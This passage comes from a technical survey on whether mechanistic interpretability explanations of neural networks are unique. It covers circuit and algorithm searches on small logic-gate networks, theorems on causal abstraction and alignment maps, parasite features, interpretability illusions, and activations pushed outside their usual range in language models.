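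The other order is to start with an algorithm and then look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Within the depth limit of this search, 56 formulas of AND, OR and NOT compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them on this network and found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each formula. That count leaves out placements already covered by another.

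The search was repeated on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, trained on several gates. Across these sizes, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

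By contrast, training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then showed no further significant change. A network trained on more gates probably has fewer spare neurons. Large language models have many more tasks and many more neurons than these networks, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

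Training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It takes 784 pixels as input and has two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. The whole network was too large to search, so they searched only the small final layers, using the activations that real images produce there. They found 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain even one. The test shows that realistic inputs don't remove the ambiguity, although the final layers were deliberately made narrow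 so that they could be searched.

### Which explanations conflict?

Most of these explanations conflict under Méloux and colleagues' definition because they differ in the algorithm or in where the network implements it, but some of the differences are only in wording. Their appendix lists the explanations of one XOR network in enough detail to compare them.

Two of the formulas that fit this network are

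$$\text{NAND}(a,b) \wedge \text{OR}(a,b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big(\text{AND}(a,b) \vee \text{NOR}(a,b)\big),$$

where NAND is the opposite of AND and NOR is the opposite of OR. One placement puts NAND in the middle neuron of the first hidden layer and OR in the right one. Another puts AND in the middle neuron and NOR in the right one. These divide up the activations in the same way and differ only in which half they call "true", so they don't conflict.

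A placement with OR in the left neuron instead of the right one does conflict with the original. Both score 100%, but the score swaps only one variable at a time, whereas the full definition of causal abstraction also covers swapping several at once. We can show that both placements must fail this stricter test:

1. Run the network on (0, 1), then copy in the left neuron's activation from a run on (0, 0). If OR is in the left neuron, it becomes false and the output should be 0. Since this placement has a perfect score, the output really is 0.
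2. Now run the network on (0, 0), and copy in the middle and right neurons' activations from a run on (0, 1). If NAND is in the middle neuron and OR is in the right one, both are now true, and the output should be 1.
3. Both procedures leave exactly the same three activations in the layer. The output is therefore 0 in both cases, and the placement with OR on the right fails.

The same argument with left and right swapped refutes the other placement. A correct account of this network must involve all three neurons, and some of the other placements with perfect scores may fail in the same way.

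Interpretations of a single circuit can conflict too. One circuit in the appendix has 24 interpretations and uses two neurons, p and q, in its first layer. In one interpretation p is NAND and q is NOR, and in another they are swapped. This is possible because each neuron has three levels of activation: high when both inputs are 0, medium when one of them is 1, and low when both are 1. Putting the boundary between 0 and 1 below the medium level makes the neuron NAND, and putting it above makes it NOR.

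An interchange intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. We run the circuit on (0, 0) and replace p's activation with its value from (0, 1), which lowers it from high to medium. If p is NAND, p is still true and the output stays at 0. If p is NOR, p becomes false and the output changes to 1. At most one interpretation can be right, but the circuit search accepts both because it checks only whether the gates are consistent with one another.

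Two different circuits in a network can each be enough to compute XOR after we delete everything else. They conflict only if someone claims that each is the only circuit the intact network relies on, and a deletion test can't establish that.

So the totals overstate the number of real competing sets of variables, and stricter interventions would rule out some of the real ones. But this holds only if the variables must be located in particular neurons.

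### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that if a network meets five conditions and we allow any invertible alignment map, interchange interventions can't rule out any algorithm that gives the right outputs. For each such algorithm, there is a map with which it passes every intervention.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, meaning we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on | It leaves plenty of activations that no input produces |
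| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | The activations then identify the input |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | The map can always find activations with the output it needs |
| The network has room for each variable in the right order, with a spare coordinate in every layer | The spare coordinate keeps a record of the input |
| The network solves the task | Runs without a swap then already match the algorithm |

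The toy network with h₁ = c + s, h₂ = c − s and y = |h₂| is small enough to show how the proof works. We number the four pictures and choose a map that turns each picture's activations into its number, written twice:

| Picture | Activations (h₁, h₂) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (3, 3) |
| Red square | (2, 0) | (4, 4) |

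We assign an algorithm's variable V to the first coordinate. This coordinate identifies the picture, so we can look up the value of any V from it. The second coordinate is the spare one.

If the base is a blue circle and the source is a red square, copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (4, 1). No picture produces (4, 1), so we can choose which activations the map converts it back to. Suppose V is the object's shape, and the algorithm outputs 1 if exactly one of V and the base picture's colour is 1. After the swap, V is "square" and the colour is still blue, so the algorithm outputs 1. We therefore convert (4, 1) to the activations (10, 1), for which y = 1.

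Suppose instead that V is the final answer, "exactly one of red and square". V is 0 for the red square, so the algorithm outputs 0 after the swap. In that case we convert (4, 1) to (10, 0), which gives y = 0.

There are twelve such mixed pairs, and infinitely many unused activations for each output. We can therefore fill in the map to suit either algorithm, or any other that solves the task, while keeping the map invertible and the network's weights unchanged. For each swap, we work out what the algorithm would output, then choose unused activations that make the network give the same output. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

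### Are the five conditions realistic?

Unlike text and images of a fixed size, inputs made of arbitrary real numbers are uncountable, though a computer can store only finitely many of them. The proof also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, without rounding.

The requirement that different inputs give different activations is more restrictive. The two-neuron network in the previous section fails it, so no map can find a variable equal to *a* in that network. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, meets this requirement with probability 1 when its weights are randomly initialized. They also checked a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs, ten times, and never found two inputs with identical activations.

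This condition resembles one from the theorems about world latents, which usually require the function from latents to activations to be one-to-one. A layer that preserves all information about the input is good for recovering latents, but that information also lets an unrestricted map fit a false algorithm.

In some networks, no activations lead to certain outputs. For example, some language models can never rank certain tokens first because their vocabulary is so large compared with the width of their last layer. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Modern networks also have plenty of room, since they are much larger than the algorithms that researchers propose for them.

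The last condition seems natural, since there is little point in asking how a network solves a task it can't solve. But the experiments show that an algorithm can get a high score even when the network fails the task.

### What happens when researchers train the maps

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity.

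Their main task compares two pairs of objects, each object being a list of four numbers. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big].$$

A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned this task almost perfectly. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the results. This algorithm's IIA was close to 100% in every layer with non-linear maps, but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate in that layer.

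They then tried the same algorithm on the network before training, with random weights. The most complex maps still scored over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. This is possible because the score counts only runs with a swap. The network's wrong answers on ordinary runs don't lower it, and after a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the right answer.

One algorithm, whose variable is the object x₁ itself, scored near 50% with every map tried. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but couldn't get above 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. The layer seems to contain the necessary information, but in a form that is hard to use. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in whether one of the pairs matched. A perfect map exists in theory, but these maps were not powerful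 enough to learn it.

A further experiment is especially useful because the researchers knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether x₃ = x₄ and at least one of x₁ = x₂ and x₅ = x₆ holds. If P, Q and R stand for the three equalities in the order x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆, two algorithms for this are

$$(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q \wedge (P \vee R).$$

The algorithms (P ∧ Q) ∨ (Q ∧ R) and Q ∧ (P ∨ R) always give the same output, but we can't work out the intermediate values of either from those of the other. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold P ∧ Q and Q ∧ R in its second layer, and another to hold Q and P ∨ R. With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to use scored about 100% in that layer, while the other algorithm scored around 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored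 close to 100% on both networks.

### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

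Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm scored almost 100% on untrained models of every size. It scored lower on the smallest models after training than before.

For the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers also tracked the score during training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start, so its score could not be used to tell when learning began. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

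We would expect the linear result if training gradually built a variable that a linear map could find. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

### The same problem in philosophy

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Over any period the rock passes through a series of physical states. We can label these to match the automaton's states in the right order, and on a loose enough definition of "implements", the rock then implements the automaton.

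David Chalmers replied that the labels must also match the object's causal structure. The object needs separate parts for the separate components of the computation, and it would have to behave correctly even in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction has similar requirements. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is striking because its maps meet these requirements for every interchange intervention, yet the choice of algorithm is still almost unrestricted.

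In a 2001 example from Oron Shagrir, two simple maps assign different computations to the same device. The device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device computes AND if we call only high voltages 1, and OR if we call medium voltages 1 as well. Both descriptions are correct, so no intervention on the device could favour one of them.

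Whether the neuron computes NAND or NOR depends on a boundary in the same way. But the task had already fixed what the inputs and the output stood for, so a swap could distinguish the two interpretations. In Shagrir's device, the labels on the inputs and outputs change too, so choosing between interpretations requires information from outside the device, such as what it is connected to.

### Which maps should count?

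One reply to the theorem is that the maps it describes are extreme overfitting, and that a good explanation should also work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the 410-million-parameter model by fitting the maps on one set of names and testing them on another. On the untrained model, even complex maps now failed, which exposed a false result that the original test had missed. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

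However, new inputs don't always help. The experiment with two known algorithms also used new test inputs, which were fresh lists of random numbers, but the wrong algorithm still scored near 100% with non-linear maps. New names were a harder test because they differed systematically from the training data, and a researcher has to guess which kinds of difference will matter.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This worked well in the experiment with known algorithms, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe this, but say they can't justify the assumption in general. Researchers had a similar dispute about how complex probes should be, and never settled it. A complex probe can learn the task by itself, while a simple one can miss information that is present.

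Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that researchers have found linear variables for many tasks, including arithmetic and factual recall. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored non-linearly. This only modestly supports the assumption that networks store variables linearly, because researchers have mostly searched with linear maps. Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are a counterexample because they store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Some false results also persist even when only linear maps are allowed.

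Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. A network implements an algorithm if some map in that class turns the network into a model that the algorithm causally abstracts. They accept this definition even when the class contains every invertible map. On that view, the theorem is correct, and every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. They add that most of these implementations explain very little.

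They illustrate the difference with two circuits for the task of comparing pairs. One computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, and then compares them. The other computes only D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer. It never computes whether the second pair matches as a separate step, but we can recover that value, since

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = (D_1 = D_2).$$

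With this map, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. But changing B₁ alone is now complicated. To set it to "match", we have to hold D₁ at "match" and rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say the second circuit doesn't really follow the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, not what counts as implementation.

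They think a good explanation helps us predict what a system will do outside the cases we have studied. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we think the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, our explanation was too general. A map built by looking up inputs one at a time doesn't let us predict this, because it has no entry for arrows.

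This makes the choice of map partly empirical. Geiger and colleagues cite work where variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variations of a task. They expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. Their standard does not guarantee a single answer either, because two conflicting algorithms could predict new behaviour equally well.

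### Is a single answer necessary?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control a network, even if another explanation would too. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The comparison works best for explanations that predict the same effects for anything we might do to the network. But the conflicting interpretations of neurons p and q predict different outputs after the same swap, so an engineer who planned to edit p would need to know which was right. The pragmatic view is therefore safest when we state the purpose in advance and test the explanation on the interventions and inputs that purpose involves.

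For readers who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the simplest candidate. They are sceptical, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and rejecting a completely different account for having one extra neuron seems arbitrary. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all the network's states, including the parts it leaves out. The joint swap that refuted both placements of OR is a small example of how this can help, because each placement ignored a neuron that affected the output.

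### Deciding when two interpretations are the same

Counting explanations also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. NAND-and-OR and its reworded version are equivalent under this rule, because we can always swap the labels "true" and "false". The OR/AND account of the two-neuron network and the single-count account are compatible but not equivalent, because a layer with one neuron could hold the count but has no separate places for OR and AND.

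Nobody can examine every possible network, so the paper offers an approximate test, called *Congruity*, for whether two networks share an interpretation. It doesn't require anyone to say what the interpretation is. For each network, the researcher first finds the circuit for a task, then alters components outside the circuit to produce variants that should work in the same way. Each round of the test makes two comparisons, one for each network. A comparison adds 1 to a running total s if two variants of the same network are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. After n rounds, the score is

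$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own relatives only about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own relatives, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

The variants are necessary because the networks with y = z₁ and y = z₂ have identical activations, so comparing them directly would not distinguish them. Altering the unused neuron scrambles z₂ in one network and z₁ in the other, so the variants should look different.

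The paper tests the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers designed six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore seems to detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

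It also gave sensible results on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and GPT-2 models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. But there were some unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small.

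A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends sentences. This fits the idea that predicting such tokens depends mainly on grammar, but this experiment had no known answer to check against.

The method has some of the problems it is meant to help with. It measures similarity with linear maps, so it may miss a shared algorithm that two networks store in different non-linear ways. Researchers using it must also know which components are outside the circuit. In a network with 85 perfect circuits, the same neuron can be essential to one circuit and absent from another, so the score could depend on which circuit the researcher found.

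## How a readable latent and an unrelated output direction can pass for one variable

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that even a linear alignment map can join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that separates inputs by some factor and one that changes the output. Swapping the factor then changes the output, so the factor falsely appears to be an internal variable. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

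### An inert neuron

A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The verb depends on the subject's number but not on its gender, so "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is".

Suppose a direction n in one layer controls the verb. Its value is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model predicts "are" when n is positive. We add a neuron q, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. We give q no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model has the same output as the original on every sentence. The activations (q, n) are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman".

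Swapping q alone has no effect because no later layer reads it. Swapping n alone has no effect because it is the same for both sentences. But suppose we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and swap the component along v = (1, 1)/√2. In general, such a swap gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

The woman's activations minus the man's are (2, 0), so the swap adds (1, 1) to the man's activations or subtracts it from the woman's:

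| Base | Source | Before the swap | After the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are |
| woman | man | (1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | is |

The source's gender now seems to determine the verb because the swap moved the gender information from q to n, which the network never does.

The match with an algorithm that gives women plural verbs is not perfect. If both base and source are women, the swap changes nothing, so the verb is still "is". When training their maps, Sutter and colleagues therefore required only that swaps within a gender leave the output unchanged.

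Real models don't need an added neuron, since they already have directions that separate subjects by gender, which they may use to choose between "he" and "she". A parasite feature requires only that the two directions operate independently in the model's normal computation. Sutter and colleagues don't define this independence formally, but they suggest two signs of it: the two directions concern unrelated facts about the data, or moving along one doesn't affect the boundary at which the other changes the output.

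### The theorem for linear maps

Let d be a direction that separates the inputs and s a direction that steers the output, both of length 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Every input with the factor has d·h above some threshold δ_d, and every input without it has d·h below −δ_d.
2. Whenever s·h is above a threshold δ_s, the network gives the output that the algorithm gives when the factor is present. Whenever s·h is below −δ_s, it gives the output for when the factor is absent.
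3. The directions d and s are not parallel, and

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max} + \delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}.$$

In the third assumption, "max" is the largest size of s·h on any input, "gap" is the smallest difference between this size and δ_s, and "spread" is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class. If all three assumptions hold, the algorithm passes every interchange intervention under some invertible linear map.

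The proof relies on the fact that a linear map can read one direction and write another. Swapping the first of the new coordinates gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w,$$

where r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The only restriction on r and w is that r·w = 1. We can therefore choose

$$r = d, \qquad w = (1 - \lambda\rho)\,d + \lambda s, \qquad \rho = d\cdot s,$$

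for any λ. Each unit of difference along d then moves the activations by k = ρ + λ(1 − ρ²) units along s, and we can give k any value by adjusting λ.

Two inputs from different classes differ by more than 2δ_d along d, so a swap between them moves the base far enough to change the output from any starting point if k is at least (max + δ_s)/2δ_d. A swap between two inputs from the same class moves the base too little to cross a threshold if k is less than gap/spread. The third assumption guarantees that some k meets both requirements.

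For example, suppose d and s are perpendicular, and d·h is between 1 and 1.2 for inputs with the factor and between −1.2 and −1 for inputs without it. Suppose also that s·h stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output changes only when s·h goes above 1 or below −1. Then k can be anywhere between 0.75 and 2.5. With k = 1, a swap between classes moves the activations by at least 2 along s, enough to take s·h from −0.5 past 1. A swap within a class moves them by at most 0.2, which is too little to change the output.

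The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary outputs match the algorithm's, because swaps within a class don't change those outputs. This holds for a model that can add and an algorithm for addition, but not for the model that writes "the woman is" and the algorithm that gives women plural verbs.

A linear probe that makes no errors would establish the first assumption, which partially answers the world-latent question. A steering experiment could establish the second. Neither result is evidence that the network connects the latent to the control direction. The theorem therefore shows that we can pass an intervention test by combining a decodable latent with a control direction, without finding an internal variable. This theorem's map doesn't look up inputs individually, as the map in the theorem about unrestricted maps does, so it should also work on new inputs that meet the same assumptions.

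Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation has to read and write the same direction and can't amplify the difference. Swapping along the sum of d and s, scaled to length 1, moves the activations along s by half the difference along d plus half the difference along s. (Their proof uses d − s, which by their own definitions pushes the output the wrong way. The sum corrects the sign.) The theorem requires

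$$\delta_d > \text{max} + \delta_s$$

and that the spreads within a class along d and s add up to less than twice the gap. The numerical example fails the first of these conditions, since 1 is less than 0.5 + 1. The inert neuron meets it because the values of q are large compared with those of n.

### Parasites in language models

To test whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. A swap then replaces one of those two coordinates.

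The first task was to make a subject's gender control the number of the verb in Pythia-1b. Training used 400 pairs of sentences, all with singular subjects, and testing used 50 new pairs. The more flexible maps made the "wrong" verb much more likely in many layers. Plain rotations also had some effect, but less consistently. Qwen2-1.5b showed the same pattern, while in GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well.

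In a second task, the prompt was "The X was Y and Z. Overall, the sentiment is", where X was a kind of food or entertainment and Y and Z were both positive or both negative adjectives. Llama-3.1-8B should use the adjectives, but DAS found a map that made the noun's topic control the sentiment. Copying from a prompt about an impressive breakfast into one about an equally impressive concert made "negative" more likely. Swaps between topics made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other, even on nouns and adjectives that the map had not been trained on. Testing on new words is not enough to rule out a parasite, because the topic direction generalises to them.

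The third case is more worrying because its algorithm, unlike the first two, is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1, and carry 1 into the tens. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for interpretability methods, includes the hypothesis that language models also have a carry variable. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, a successful swap of the carry variable should change the answer from 91 to 81.

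Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. The more flexible maps succeeded, especially in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. Because the method also worked with amounts that make no sense for a carry, such as 7, its success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable. Researchers could test other methods the same way, by checking whether they also find effects that make no sense.

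They also deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, and the network could still add almost as well. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes in the same layer left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13).

This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the plane's importance, because language models can compensate when researchers delete a component they normally use. It also doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama, which could take another form that these maps can't find. The test is no use for gender and verbs, because the model can't assign verbs by gender, so there is no such ability for a deletion to damage.

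### Mapping the outcomes

Checking the whole plane is more informative. Sutter and colleagues moved a random prompt's activations to points all over it and recorded how the output changed at each one. They then marked where unaltered prompts lie.

If a variable is real, each prompt should lie in the region that produces its own output. This held in a Pythia-1b control where the subject's number determined the verb. Prompts with singular subjects lay in the region for singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs.

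In the maps for gender and for the carry, two groups of prompts lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change. The regions that changed the output in either direction lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal. If we plot the inert neuron's q on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical axis, we get a similar picture, with men and women on the left and right and singular and plural verbs at the bottom and top.

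The right angle between the diagonals is a useful sign but not a requirement, since the theorem allows any two directions that are not parallel. A linear map can also change angles, so it is safer to check whether each group of prompts already lies in the region for the output it is supposed to cause.

### The earlier dispute about illusions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a special case called an interpretability illusion. It combines a *disconnected* direction, which separates inputs but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but barely varies between inputs.

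They illustrate it with a network that copies its input x:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. If we run the network on a base input of x = 1 and copy in the third neuron's value from a source input of x = 5, we get y = 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which makes the activations (3, 2, 1) and also gives y = 5. We can't tell from the output alone which swap used the network's normal route.

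Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier research had found that attention heads, which move information between words, write a signal about the position of the repeated name in layers 7 and 8, and that heads in later layers read it. Layer 8's MLP, a block of neurons between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in this MLP and another in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

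| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "later weights" means only those of three heads known to matter for this task, so other heads can still read the part they ignore.)

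Unlike the direction in the residual stream, the one in the MLP depends heavily on a part that can't affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common because the MLP's output weights turn 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. DAS even found an effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

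Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They saw no reason why a genuine representation should avoid directions that later weights ignore, since natural inputs vary in those directions. They also considered the strongest swap in the MLP a failure to find anything, because it flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended using preferences instead of flipped answers, arguing that several components may share a signal, so each can matter without flipping the answer by itself.

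Wu and colleagues tested the third neuron, the copying network's normal route, by keeping only the part of its direction that later weights read. Swapping along that part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The swap has only 20% of its original effect, so the test seems to reject the right answer.

However, this calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss worse, but rescaling removes the loss and gives an output of 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron does. So the test can't separate the normal route from the illusion in this network, with or without rescaling. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that using ignored directions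 is not in itself a sign of error.

The two sides were closer than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

*Parasite Features* shifts the argument away from directions the network ignores. Sutter and colleagues think the fault lies in connecting two things that the network processes separately, even if it uses both. Removing ignored directions wouldn't expose a parasite that reads gender from a direction the model uses for pronouns. Makelov and colleagues had recommended running DAS on the residual stream and checking the results in other ways. Running it there is not enough, because the parasites in Pythia and Llama were in the residual stream.

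### Activations outside the usual range

A dormant direction affects the output only when an intervention gives it a value that natural inputs don't. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied more generally how interventions produce unnatural activations. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They proved that swapping coordinates can produce such *divergent* activations unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found divergence in practice with DAS, SAE reconstructions and a method that adds the average difference between two classes.

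Divergence can be harmless if later layers ignore it, or if they use only a coordinate's sign and the sign stays the same. It is more serious when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
a_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
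a_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs class A if their sum is positive. Class A has two natural inputs and class B has two:

| Activations h | Origin | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
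| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | first B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the output changes to A as intended. But the edit changes the output through the third neuron, which no natural input activates. If we move the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the output is B again. An edit can also seem harmless in the contexts researchers test but change the output in others.

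As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the intended values of the algorithm's variables, and penalise the distance between the swapped activations and that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small synthetic network, training with the penalty alone gave maps that worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

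A parasite can be hard to detect by divergence alone, because its steering direction may be active in normal use. When the swap moves the man's activations to (0, 0.5), n has the same value as for any plural subject. The penalty might still help. Natural activations for a singular woman are at (1, −0.5), where the model predicts "is", so the penalty would pull the swapped activations back towards the singular verb. Grant and colleagues didn't test this case, and they warn that reducing divergence isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

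## What knowing the weights changes in the theorems

Researchers found parasite features and hidden pathways in networks where they could read and change every weight. Statisticians proved most identifiability theorems for people who have many observations but no access to the process that produced them. White-box access might therefore seem to make the theorems irrelevant.

The theorems about world latents depend on assumptions about z and the unknown mixing function g. Only the activations h = f(x) involve the network, so knowing the weights can help only through f.

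### The mixing function is still unknown

Suppose z′ = m(z) is another permitted set of latents and g′ = g∘m⁻¹ is a permitted mixing function. As with the uniform square, g′(z′) = g(z) = x for every sample. The activations and output are therefore the same too, whatever the network computes, so knowing f can't help us choose between z and z′.

Anyone who has x and the weights can compute h, so h contains no information about the latents that x lacks. If f is one-to-one, the activations narrow the latents down to the same equivalence class as the inputs do. If f discards information, that class is larger. Training another model on the activations doesn't avoid the problem. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q has the same reconstruction error if we insert any invertible map a and its inverse between them, because (q∘a)(a⁻¹(r(x))) = q(r(x)).

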